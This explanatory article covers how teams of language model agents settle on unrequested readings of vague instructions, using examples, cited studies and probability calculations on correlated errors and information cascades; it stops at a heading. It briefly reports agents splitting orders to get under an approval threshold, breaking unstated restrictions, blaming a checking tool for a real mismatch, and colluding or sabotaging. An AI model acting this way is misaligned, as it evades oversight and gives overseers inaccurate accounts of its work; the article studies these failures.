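# Shared confabulation of goals among cooperating language model agents

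## What it means for a team of agents to invent a shared goal

Shared confabulation of a goal occurs when a team of AI agents ends up working towards a goal that nobody set. It starts when a person gives the team an instruction that leaves something open. One agent fills the gap with a guess, and the other agents confirm it. Every agent may do its own part competently, so the result can be complete, consistent and well tested, and still be something the person never wanted.

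### Agents, contexts and teams

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next word. An agent is a language model that works in steps towards a task, using tools, memory or messages to other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the usual loop. The model writes a plan and chooses an action, such as a database query. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next step. Verbs such as "guess" and "confirm" describe what an agent writes and does. They don't imply human-like thought, a caveat that Reid and colleagues also apply to "plan" and "reason".

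An agent's context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, including the instruction, its own earlier steps, tool results, and messages. The model can draw only on this text and what it learned in training. If the person who gave the instruction mentioned something in a meeting and nobody typed it in, the agent does not have it.

An agent team is several agents that work on one task and read each other's output. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes such teams in Claude Code, the AI company's programming tool. A lead agent starts teammates, and the team has a mailbox for messages between agents and a shared list of tasks. Each teammate has its own context, which begins with the project's standing files and a prompt written by the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user. Unless the user writes to a teammate directly, it receives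 the user's wishes only in the lead's words. Some teammates must submit a plan before they change anything, but the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The software also labels messages that come from another agent and not from the user, but the label doesn't show whether a message's content can be traced to anything the user wanted.

Teams can be much larger. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, ran one lead and 999 helpers, which kept their instructions, tasks and notes in a shared database. The researchers prompted helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear, so a helper's question went to another agent rather than a person. This probably mattered little in that run because the job was specified much more precisely than most office work. The team had 60 mathematical statements, each needing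 a proof that a computer could check.

### The customer list

A vague task is an instruction that fits several results and leaves open which one the person wants. A reading is one specific interpretation of the task, and the intended reading is the one the person had in mind.

Suppose a sales manager tells a team of agents to "clean up the customer list before Friday's launch". This could mean removing duplicate entries or removing customers who have not bought for a year, and the agents would delete different records in each case. A customer who appears once and last bought three years ago would stay on the list under the first reading but not the second. A customer who appears twice and bought yesterday would lose one entry under the first reading and keep both under the second.

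*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. The manager's instruction is both ambiguous and vague. "Clean up" could mean A or B, and even if it means A, it is unclear whether two entries with the same surname and address are one customer or a married couple. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) adds that whether a request is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording. If the project folder contained last week's email from the manager complaining about double mailings, the agents would have little left to guess.

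Here there is no such email. One agent writes into the shared plan that the goal is to remove duplicates. A second agent reviews the plan and calls it sound, which is true in the sense that its steps would remove duplicates. A third agent starts later, reads the plan and the favourable review, and cites both as reasons to merge records. If the manager meant B, the list goes out on Friday with lapsed customers still on it, and the team reports success.

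The process has four steps:

1. The instruction has a gap. Nothing in the manager's words, or in any agent's context, favours A over B.
2. An agent guesses. It writes down one reading and does not mark it as a guess.
3. Other agents confirm the guess. They may be following the first agent, or they may run on the same model and would have guessed the same thing anyway. Either way the manager has told them nothing new.
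4. The team treats the guess as given. Later agents stop weighing A against B, and the goal line in the plan has the same standing as the manager's own sentence.

Shared confabulation of a goal is the end state in which a team firmly believes a reading that the instruction does not support and that the agents have confirmed only with each other. Reading A is unsupported because the instruction permits it but gives no reason to prefer it. If one agent had asked the manager and she had answered "yes, duplicates", the same belief in the same plan would be well founded.

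A single agent can make the guess on its own, which She and colleagues call interpretation-level misalignment. In their example, a user asks an agent to "handle" payment requests, which could mean paying them, rejecting them or notifying the user. The agent simply pays the overdue ones. They class this action as misaligned, even though the user's words allow it, because nothing justified choosing that reading over the others.

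In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agent errors, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) place the same mistake at the start of an agent's work. They write the inferred intention as *I* = Understand(*b*₀, *g*), where *g* is the goal as the user expressed it and *b*₀ is the agent's initial picture of its situation. The agent then splits *I* into smaller intentions and makes a plan for each. An error in *I* therefore affects every later step, however well the agent carries it out. In a team, the agents also confirm *I* to one another, which removes any sign that it was a guess.

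The errors that could lead a team to invent a goal are common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts recorded failures of agent teams by type. Of 1,390 records with a failure of reasoning or task understanding, 764 contained an unsupported assumption or a guess, and 351 a misread question. The wording of these questions fixed what the agents should have looked for, such as a particular entity or relation, so the counts do not measure how often a team settles on one reading of a task that was open to interpretation.

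### Why "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a man with memory loss from brain damage, who has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. When asked how he then has four children, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. Henry fills the gap in his memory with something plausible and believes it, so he isn't deceiving anybody. Healthy people do something similar. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson that Bortolotti discusses, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, strongly tended to take the one furthest to the right, and then explained the choice by its softness or colour.

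"Confabulation" fits what happens to the customer list because the manager's sentence did not choose between A and B, and the agents supplied the choice themselves. They are not lying, because a liar knows the truth and states something else, and no agent on the team knows which reading she intended. "Misunderstanding" is closer, but it suggests that she sent a definite message and the agents garbled it. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) also prefer "confabulation" to the more popular "hallucination" for models, on the grounds that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing.

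A confabulation can turn out to be true. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that falsity should not be part of the definition, since the same process may produce an accurate or an inaccurate memory. Bortolotti agrees, and identifies confabulations by their lack of relevant evidence. So if the manager did mean duplicates, the team still confabulated its goal and was right by luck. Its success on this job is then poor evidence that it will succeed on the next one.

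Machine-learning researchers have not settled on a meaning for "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, the kind that change when a model answers the same question with a different random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for nearly the reverse, a wrong output that persists whatever one changes when running the model. An invented goal may vary from run to run, or a model may give the same reading of a task every time although the task allows several. The older, psychiatric sense covers both cases, because it depends on whether a claim has grounds, not on whether the claim is stable. But Henry confabulates alone, so applying the word to a group whose members vouch for each other extends its meaning.

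### Four failures that look similar

Agents can agree on a false fact. *PARLEY* (2026), a set of puzzles that two agents must solve together, includes a run in which the checking tool reported one remaining difference between the agents' grids. Both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the tool. This run has the mutual confirmation and misplaced confidence of an invented shared goal, but whether the grids matched was a fact the agents already had the means to check. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes another case from the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, in which agents pursued a contact list that did not exist. They could have checked that too, but no tool can check whether reading A is what the manager wants.

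An agent can also drift from a goal that was clear. Reid and colleagues note that agents may forget earlier instructions or lose track of the overall objective as their context fills up. If the manager had written "remove duplicate entries and nothing else", an agent that began deleting lapsed customers on its fortieth step would be drifting, and rereading the instruction would expose the mistake. Rereading a vague instruction would not settle whether those customers should be deleted.

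Conflicting goals are a different problem. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in inventory. The cash agent demands approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which several users shared a resource, such as a budget. In all four test environments, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Conflicts like the retailer's leave signs that a supervisor may notice, such as orders that bounce back and forth. A team that has invented its goal doesn't produce these signs, because its members agree.

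Finally, collusion involves agents working together against the interests of the people they serve. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage, as well as coordination failures, in experiments on groups of Claude agents. The agents with the customer list have no aim of their own to protect. If the manager looked in on Thursday and said she had meant the lapsed customers, they might have to undo a lot of work, but they would have no reason to resist or to hide what they had done.

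### Why a wrong goal is harder to catch than a wrong fact

Lin and colleagues follow earlier research in sorting language-model errors into two kinds. Factuality errors conflict with the world, and a reference work or a measurement can reveal them. Faithfulness errors depart from what the user supplied, and comparing the output with the user's text can reveal them. Neither check catches Reading A, because it contradicts no fact and nothing in the wording of the instruction.

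The second check is even weaker in a team. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which studies how single errors spread through agent teams, counts a claim as unfaithful if the agent's evidence contradicts it or fails to support it. That evidence includes messages from earlier agents as well as the original instruction. In the customer list example, the first agent's claim that the goal is to remove duplicates counts as an error because nothing supports it. When the third agent writes the same sentence, it can cite a plan and a review. The claim now counts as supported because it has passed through the team, so an inspector who looks only at the third agent's work will find no error.

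One can instead trace the claim back to its origin, as She and colleagues propose for single agents. Before an action goes ahead, a separate check tests whether it rests on evidence in the user's request, the tool descriptions or the record of earlier tool calls, and whether that evidence leaves only one possible interpretation of the request. Such a check can detect that information is missing but can't supply it, because only the manager knows it. She and colleagues therefore want the agent in the "handle" example to show the user the pending requests and ask.

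Even the manager may not have a complete answer. She may never have thought about married couples at one address, and may only work out what she wants when somebody asks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that when a model settles a meaning, people lose the chance to work it out by discussing it. The "intended reading" is therefore partly an idealisation, which works well for the choice between A and B but less well for details like the married couples.

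Wrong facts also tend to cause visible errors eventually, such as a program crash or a total that doesn't add up. A wrong goal is harder to detect because the agents check their work against that same goal. If they wrongly believe their task is to remove duplicates, they count the remaining duplicates, find none, and mark the task as complete.

The same difficulty affects the research. Most experiments on how agents influence each other use questions with a known answer, so that experimenters can score who was right. These experiments can show how readily an agent gives way to its peers, and there is no obvious reason for that pressure to vanish when the subject is a goal. It is less safe to assume that their findings on correction also apply to goals. An agent that is right about a sum can persuade its teammates by working it through, but an agent that favours reading B has no comparable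 proof to offer. A team will therefore probably find it harder to correct its own wrong readings than its own wrong answers, but this is an inference that experiments with known answers cannot test.

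## How agents fill in a vague task, and why similar agents fill it in alike

Unless it stops to ask, an agent told to "clean up the customer list" has to decide whether to remove duplicates or lapsed customers before it can delete anything. If agents chose at random, some members of a team would plan to remove duplicates and others to remove lapsed customers, and the conflict would show that the instruction was ambiguous. Often their plans agree, though, because a model tends to interpret the same vague words the same way each time, and models from different companies share more of these habits than one might expect.

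### One model, one reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had models write short programs from descriptions that fit several different programs, including the intended one. Two readings of a description are easy to compare here because one can run both programs on the same inputs. Richter and Papadakis sample *k* programs from a model and put two in the same cluster if their outputs match on every test input. Each cluster counts as one reading. If all *k* programs fall into one cluster although the description allows several, the model shows semantic collapse on that task.

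Collapse into a single cluster is harmless if that cluster is the intended program and harmful otherwise. The outputs look the same either way, so only someone who knows which program was intended can tell whether the collapse is harmful.

One example comes from MBPP, a set of Python exercises for beginners. The exercise is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program that returns the largest number of either kind every time, but the exercise's tests require the largest whole number. Given a list with 3, 7.5 and a word, the program returns 7.5, while the tests require 3. Both readings are defensible, and the ten or so words of the exercise don't specify whether decimals count.

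The full experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all from 2025, on 378 MBPP exercises, 164 problems from a similar set, HumanEval, and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model wrote ten programs per task, first from the original description and then from versions with deliberate gaps. The MBPP exercises had three such versions, one ambiguous, one incomplete and one contradictory.

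| Benchmark | Detrimental collapse on original tasks | Change on vague versions |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 10–16% of tasks | 1.45 to 5.53 times as much (23–55% of tasks) |
| HumanEval | from about 3% | 1.07 to 3.67 times as much |
| LiveCodeBench | 18–32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times as much |

Vagueness made the programs 2.79 times as varied on average. But on 50% to 73% of the vague MBPP exercises, depending on the model and the kind of gap, all ten programs still behaved identically.

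The LiveCodeBench row is probably weak evidence of how models read a task. Those problems are hard, and a model can get a hard problem wrong in the same way each time without having misread it. Their descriptions also include sample inputs and outputs, which fill some of the gaps. MBPP is the better guide. Its 23–55% shows how often a model gave one fixed answer when it could not have known the right one. This is not a rate of careless reading, because the original tests still define the intended program after the description is rewritten, and a contradictory description may give no way to work out what that program is.

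Ten matching programs do not prove collapse. By the formula Richter and Papadakis use, a second reading could still turn up in as many as about 26% of draws (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 programs per task, which would cost $391 for one pass through MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten per task. With 25 programs per task, between 24% and 62% of the vague MBPP exercises remained collapsed. Raising the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, helped a little. On the original MBPP exercises, it cut GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%.

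Some programming tools generate several programs for a task and question the user only if the programs behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini, using a second model as a user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP exercises, the tool produced a wrong program without asking any questions in 23.0% of tasks. Its questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, but each remaining task still ended in a single wrong reading. The tool could ask only about differences between programs the model had already written, so if two wrong programs differed on a rare input, it asked about that input.

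Sampling one model ten times is much like running ten agents on it that have read the same context but have not yet received any messages. This experiment therefore directly measures how agents interpret a task, and it is more relevant to the customer list than most evidence on agent teams. However, its tasks are small, and no agent in it reads another's work.

### Asking, assuming or noticing nothing

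An agent can ask instead of guessing. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents do. They took 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, and wrote six vague versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For instance, a request for an exact line count became either a request for a suitable summary (an ambiguous goal) or a request that named the input file without saying what to produce (a missing goal). Five models ran each version in four harnesses (the software that assembles an agent's context and runs its tools). With the fully specified originals and three runs of each combination, that made 20,160 runs.

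Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs on the original tasks, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. They asked for clarification in 13.2% of runs with an ambiguous goal and 31.8% with a missing one, but in only about 5% when it was unclear what they were allowed to do. When those restrictions were left out, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than on the originals, and broke at least one unstated restriction every time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that run software systems. Given incomplete instructions, they acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended.

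How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the vague versions of the tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. When an agent asked, they substituted its results on the fully specified task. With ambiguous goals, the success rate would have risen by only 6.6 percentage points, because agents hadn't asked in most of the runs where they needed an answer.

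Agents ask clarifying questions far more often when they have a tool for asking. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from longer tasks to make 285 vague variants, and gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user. GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of runs on tool-use tasks, 87% on office tasks and 81% on code repair. Gemini 3 Flash used it in 50%, 32% and 0%. The answers helped Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve all the original tool-use tasks but only 47% of the vague ones without questions and 78% with them. How often agents asked also depended on what they knew about the user. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its prompt described a supervisor waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive.

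Both studies suggest that agents are less likely to notice a gap in a task when vague wording covers it than when the detail is left out. In AM-Bench, agents asked less than half as often about an ambiguous goal as about a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the phrase could make them notice that something was missing. "Clean up" is vague in the same way as "the file".

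The high asking rates in LHAW should be treated with further caution because they come from tasks where the missing information was more likely to get in an agent's way. Pu and colleagues wanted tasks that agents could not finish without that information, so they reasonably discarded variants in which every run reached the same unintended result and a judging model found that this result satisfied the shortened instruction. In their example, a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. The discarded variants are the ones most like the customer list, where every agent can finish a job that looks complete.

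In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded whether agents writing research reports asked about missing details, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. To see what people tend to leave out, they first compared the opening and final questions that three junior researchers put to a research agent. They then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three benchmarks. With all such details removed, the three agents tested showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. They stated an assumption in 6% to 51% of runs and asked for clarification in 0.2% to 18%.

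The reports remained well sourced but fit the original question less well. In the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. One question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and when the surgery was no longer mentioned, the answer shifted to patients who cough up blood.

Agents that stated an assumption did no better than agents that noticed nothing, and in three of the four kinds of vague question their answers lost more quality. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents notice may be the larger ones, so the comparison does not show that stating an assumption does harm. Stating an assumption is still useful in a team, because the other agents can see that someone guessed.

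Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer the same question directly when asked to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports a similar tendency to resolve ambiguity outside technical work, with only 9 of 72 responses by three models to ambiguous social situations leaving the uncertainty open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace this to training, which pushes models towards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging.

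*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) analyses a building task in which human participants rarely asked about ambiguous wording and preferred to act on a presumption, while models sometimes did ask. Guesses can be correct. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested models on 60 plausible requirements and found that they often met requirements nobody had stated, though they did so inconsistently and might stop after an update. Guessing also saves time, since a manager who had to approve every small inference would gain little by delegating. It is a problem in the customer list example because A and B are both ordinary requests, and a model with a strong habit of choosing one gives no sign that it had a choice.

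### Several agents on one model

When Anthropic ran groups of Claude agents, many of them made identical choices. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the agents in one group were each asked to create "something impressive", over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by simulating light.

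Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their context, the software around them and their underlying model. If all three are the same, the agents will mostly act alike, even with a vast range of options. Anthropic expects more variety in the outside world, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

The agents that built ray tracers interpreted a very vague instruction, "something impressive", in the same way. But they could also talk to each other, and the account doesn't show whether each would have built a ray tracer alone or got the idea from the group. The shared branch name is better evidence of a common habit because the agents started at the same time, but choosing a branch name is a smaller decision than choosing a goal.

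Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, use "semantic collapse" in a different sense, to mean the narrowing of what a long conversation is about. Three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no task, topic or roles. The researchers turned each stretch of text into a vector representing its meaning and measured the distance between vectors, where 0 means they point in the same direction. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.192 from its first ten rounds, although the vocabulary kept growing. Reddit discussions between people, matched by topic and length, ranged more widely.

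Since no one set the agents a task, this experiment cannot show how they would read one, but it does offer evidence about causes. The same levelling-off occurred when a single model continued from its own output, so it did not depend on other agents. Neither combining models from different families nor any of the twelve other kinds of change that Kong and colleagues tried reliably widened the range, though they ran most conditions only three times per model and could have missed a modest benefit. Different models' outputs ended up only partly overlapping in meaning, and a classifier could still tell which model had written what. A mixed team might therefore have more than one default reading of a task, even if each member keeps to its own.

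### Different models, similar answers

There is little evidence on whether models from different companies interpret vague tasks the same way. The most direct evidence comes from logic, where several formal definitions of "not" are in use and can give different answers to the same problem. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models 120 problems without saying which definition applied. The problems fell into four groups of 30, and within each group Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave the same answer all 30 times. Models with openly available weights varied much more, so the default shared by the two companies' models is not a property of language models in general.

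A second study used one long specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used agents to repeat a 1986 software experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program, a decision procedure for launching an interceptor missile. The agents used 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of their versions passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

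The human programmers of 1986 had also failed together more often than chance would predict. Some of the likeness must therefore come from the text that everybody reads, and replacing one model with another does not remove that part. Variety still helped in this experiment, where taking the majority output of three versions cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Majority voting worked because most versions were right on nearly every input. On a vague task where most agents share a default, a vote would return that default.

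Most other evidence concerns facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In one set of results, covering 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Using better models may therefore reduce the variety within a team.

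Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to the manager's problem because it calls for judgement. They measured how far each rating differed from a human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.65 (0 would mean they were unrelated, and 1 that they moved in perfect step).

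Later work has found the same in other fields:

- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the models knew the answer to 98.4%.
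- On questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them.

Models from different families can still give similar answers. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen with a Gemma model. The larger Qwen's errors were more like Gemma's than the smaller Qwen's.

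Researchers disagree about how far this similarity extends to open-ended requests, which resemble vague tasks because they have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected responses to 100 such requests and concluded that each model repeats itself and that different models produce strikingly similar text. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the measure used would rate any two answers to the same request as similar. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original threshold for convergence. Pairs from the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest. The critique also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

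### What agreement is worth

Suppose five agents each read the manager's instruction without seeing each other's plans, and all five choose A. How much does their agreement raise the probability that she meant A?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Say that 60% of managers who write this sentence mean A, so the odds in favour of A start at 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Let *p* be the probability that an agent chooses A when the manager means A, and *q* the probability that it chooses A when she means B. If the agents' choices are otherwise independent, five choices of A multiply the odds by *p*/*q* five times:

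odds after = 1.5 × (*p*/*q*)⁵

If agents have a strong habit of reading "clean up" as removing duplicates, *p* might be 0.95 and *q* 0.90. Then (0.95/0.90)⁵ is about 1.31, and the odds rise to 1.97. Agreement among all five agents therefore raises the probability of A from 0.60 to only about 0.66.

For agents that respond to what the manager wants, with *p* = 0.80 and *q* = 0.30, the factor is about 135, the odds rise to 202, and the probability of A is about 0.995. Each of these agents is less likely to choose A than an agent with the strong habit, but their agreement is much stronger evidence for A. About 91 agents with the strong habit would all have to choose A to provide as much evidence as five of these agents.

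Any gap between *p* and *q* has to come from evidence in the agents' contexts. If managers who mean A and managers who mean B write exactly the same words, and the agents have no other evidence, *p* and *q* are equal and the probability of A stays at 0.60 however many agents agree. Complete semantic collapse is the case where *p* and *q* are both 1. The values 0.95 and 0.90 allow for faint clues, such as slightly different wording from managers who have duplicates in mind. To reach 0.80 and 0.30, the agents would need something like last week's email about double mailings.

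When the agents have a strong habit of choosing A, a single agent that chooses B is more informative than one that chooses A. An agent chooses B with probability 0.05 if the manager means A and 0.10 if she means B, so a choice of B halves the odds that she means A. If four agents choose A and one chooses B, the probability that she means A is about 0.48, lower than before any agent read the instruction. A majority vote would still pick A, because it gives the more informative choice no extra weight.

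Another way to discount agreement is to ask how many independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose *n* opinions are numbers with the same variance *s*², and each pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With fully independent opinions it would be *s*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

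Ten agents with *r* = 0.8 count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the result never rises above 1/*r*, which here is 1.25.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied this formula to rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They used 2.51 million answers from 15 models, all given before any communication. Errors by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.10 independent ones. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.591, which raised that number to 1.65. Teams of 30 agents running the same model had a typical error only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than single-model teams, but no mixture was more accurate than its best model.

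Putting the correlations from these studies into the formula shows what a group of ten would be worth:

| Errors compared | Correlation | Ten opinions count as about |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates, same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Rough estimates, different models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Questions about images, same family | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Questions about images, different families | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts, models of three companies | 0.77 | 1.3 |
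| Forecasts, people | 0.1–0.3 | 2.7–5.3 |

These correlations come from questions with known answers, and the formula describes averages of numbers rather than choices between A and B. No comparable figure exists for how agents read a vague office task. The correlation for two agents on the same model could well be higher than those in the table, because nothing in the task corrects a wrong reading.

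The two calculations partly describe the same fault, so applying both discounts in full would count part of it twice. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on any one question, teammates' answers scattered independently around their model's usual answer. The high correlation arose because that usual answer was off by the same amount for every copy. The five agents with the customer list may likewise choose independently, each with a 90% or 95% chance of A. They agree before reading each other's messages because they share a habit.

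## When later agents copy earlier ones

Agents on a team rarely choose at the same time. When the third agent starts on the customer list, the plan already includes "remove duplicates" and the second agent has called the plan sound. Following the earlier agents can be reasonable, since they may have seen something the third has not. But economists have found that when everyone reasons this way, a group of perfectly rational people can settle on the wrong option and keep choosing it.

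### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describe the process. In the simplest version, people choose one after another between two options. Only one option is right, and at the start each is equally likely to be. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to the right option with probability *p*. The signals are independent, so one misleading signal doesn't make the next more likely to mislead. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own signal.

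Suppose that agents play this game, that *p* is 0.7, and that A is the right option.

1. The first agent follows its signal, so it chooses A with probability 0.7.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two choices match, the third agent copies them, whatever its own signal. If they differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

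After two choices, the probabilities are:

- both right: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595
- both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195
- one of each: 0.21

The odds that A is right start at 1, and the first choice of A multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second choice of A is weaker evidence because the second agent may have flipped a coin. After seeing A chosen, the second agent chooses A with probability 0.85 if A is right and 0.65 if A is wrong, so its choice multiplies the odds by only 1.31. The odds are now 3.05, or a 75% chance that A is right. If the third agent's own signal points to B, the odds fall to 1.31, and A is still more likely to be right, at 57%. The third agent therefore chooses A whatever its own signal, and its choice gives the fourth agent no information. The fourth agent and every later agent face the same odds of 3.05.

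Cascades start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten choices is 0.21⁵, or about 0.0004. In the long run, 75% of sequences settle on the right option, from 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), and 25% on the wrong one. An agent that ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing earlier choices, however many, reduces the error rate by only about five percentage points. If 11 agents had shared their signals and followed the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time.

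The rule for ties affects how often cascades are wrong. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) have each agent follow its own signal when the evidence is balanced. Two matching choices then always reflect two matching signals, and the share of wrong cascades falls from 25% to 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. This rule doesn't help the second agent, but it helps every later one.

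Banerjee's model is closer to a vague task because people choose from a whole range of options, only the exactly right one earns a reward, and some people have no signal at all. People can still herd onto a wrong option, because an option that someone else has picked has a real chance of being exactly right, while a nearby one has almost none.

### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on the evidence of its first few choices, however long it runs. Suppose everyone in the example receives a note pointing to B, and such notes are right only 57% of the time. The note is much weaker evidence than a private signal, but it lowers the odds on A from 3.05 to 2.30. An agent whose own signal also points to B will now choose B, so private signals affect choices again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with conformity based on punishment or a wish to fit in, which grows stronger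 as more people join.

They illustrate such a reversal with 84 farmers in a New Mexico village who could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

Once a cascade has begun, new public evidence can only help, because the agents' choices no longer provide any, but evidence released before the first choice can do harm. Suppose a public note is right 71% of the time and private signals 70%. The first agent and everyone after it follow the note even if their own signals disagree, so the group ends up right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without the note. Repeated releases eventually lead everyone to the right option. With signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the chance of being in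 the right cascade after 1,000 choices is 0.81 without public evidence, 0.86 with one release on average, and 0.98 with ten.

A well-informed first chooser has the same effect as an early public note. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that if everyone knows the first person's signal is even slightly better than their own, they all follow it immediately, and the group acts on a single signal. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces the influence of senior judges on the others. A lead agent that writes the plan before any other agent has spoken increases this kind of influence. The lead may well be the best-informed member of the team, since it has read the conversation with the user, but the team then acts only on what the lead knew.

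### People in the laboratory

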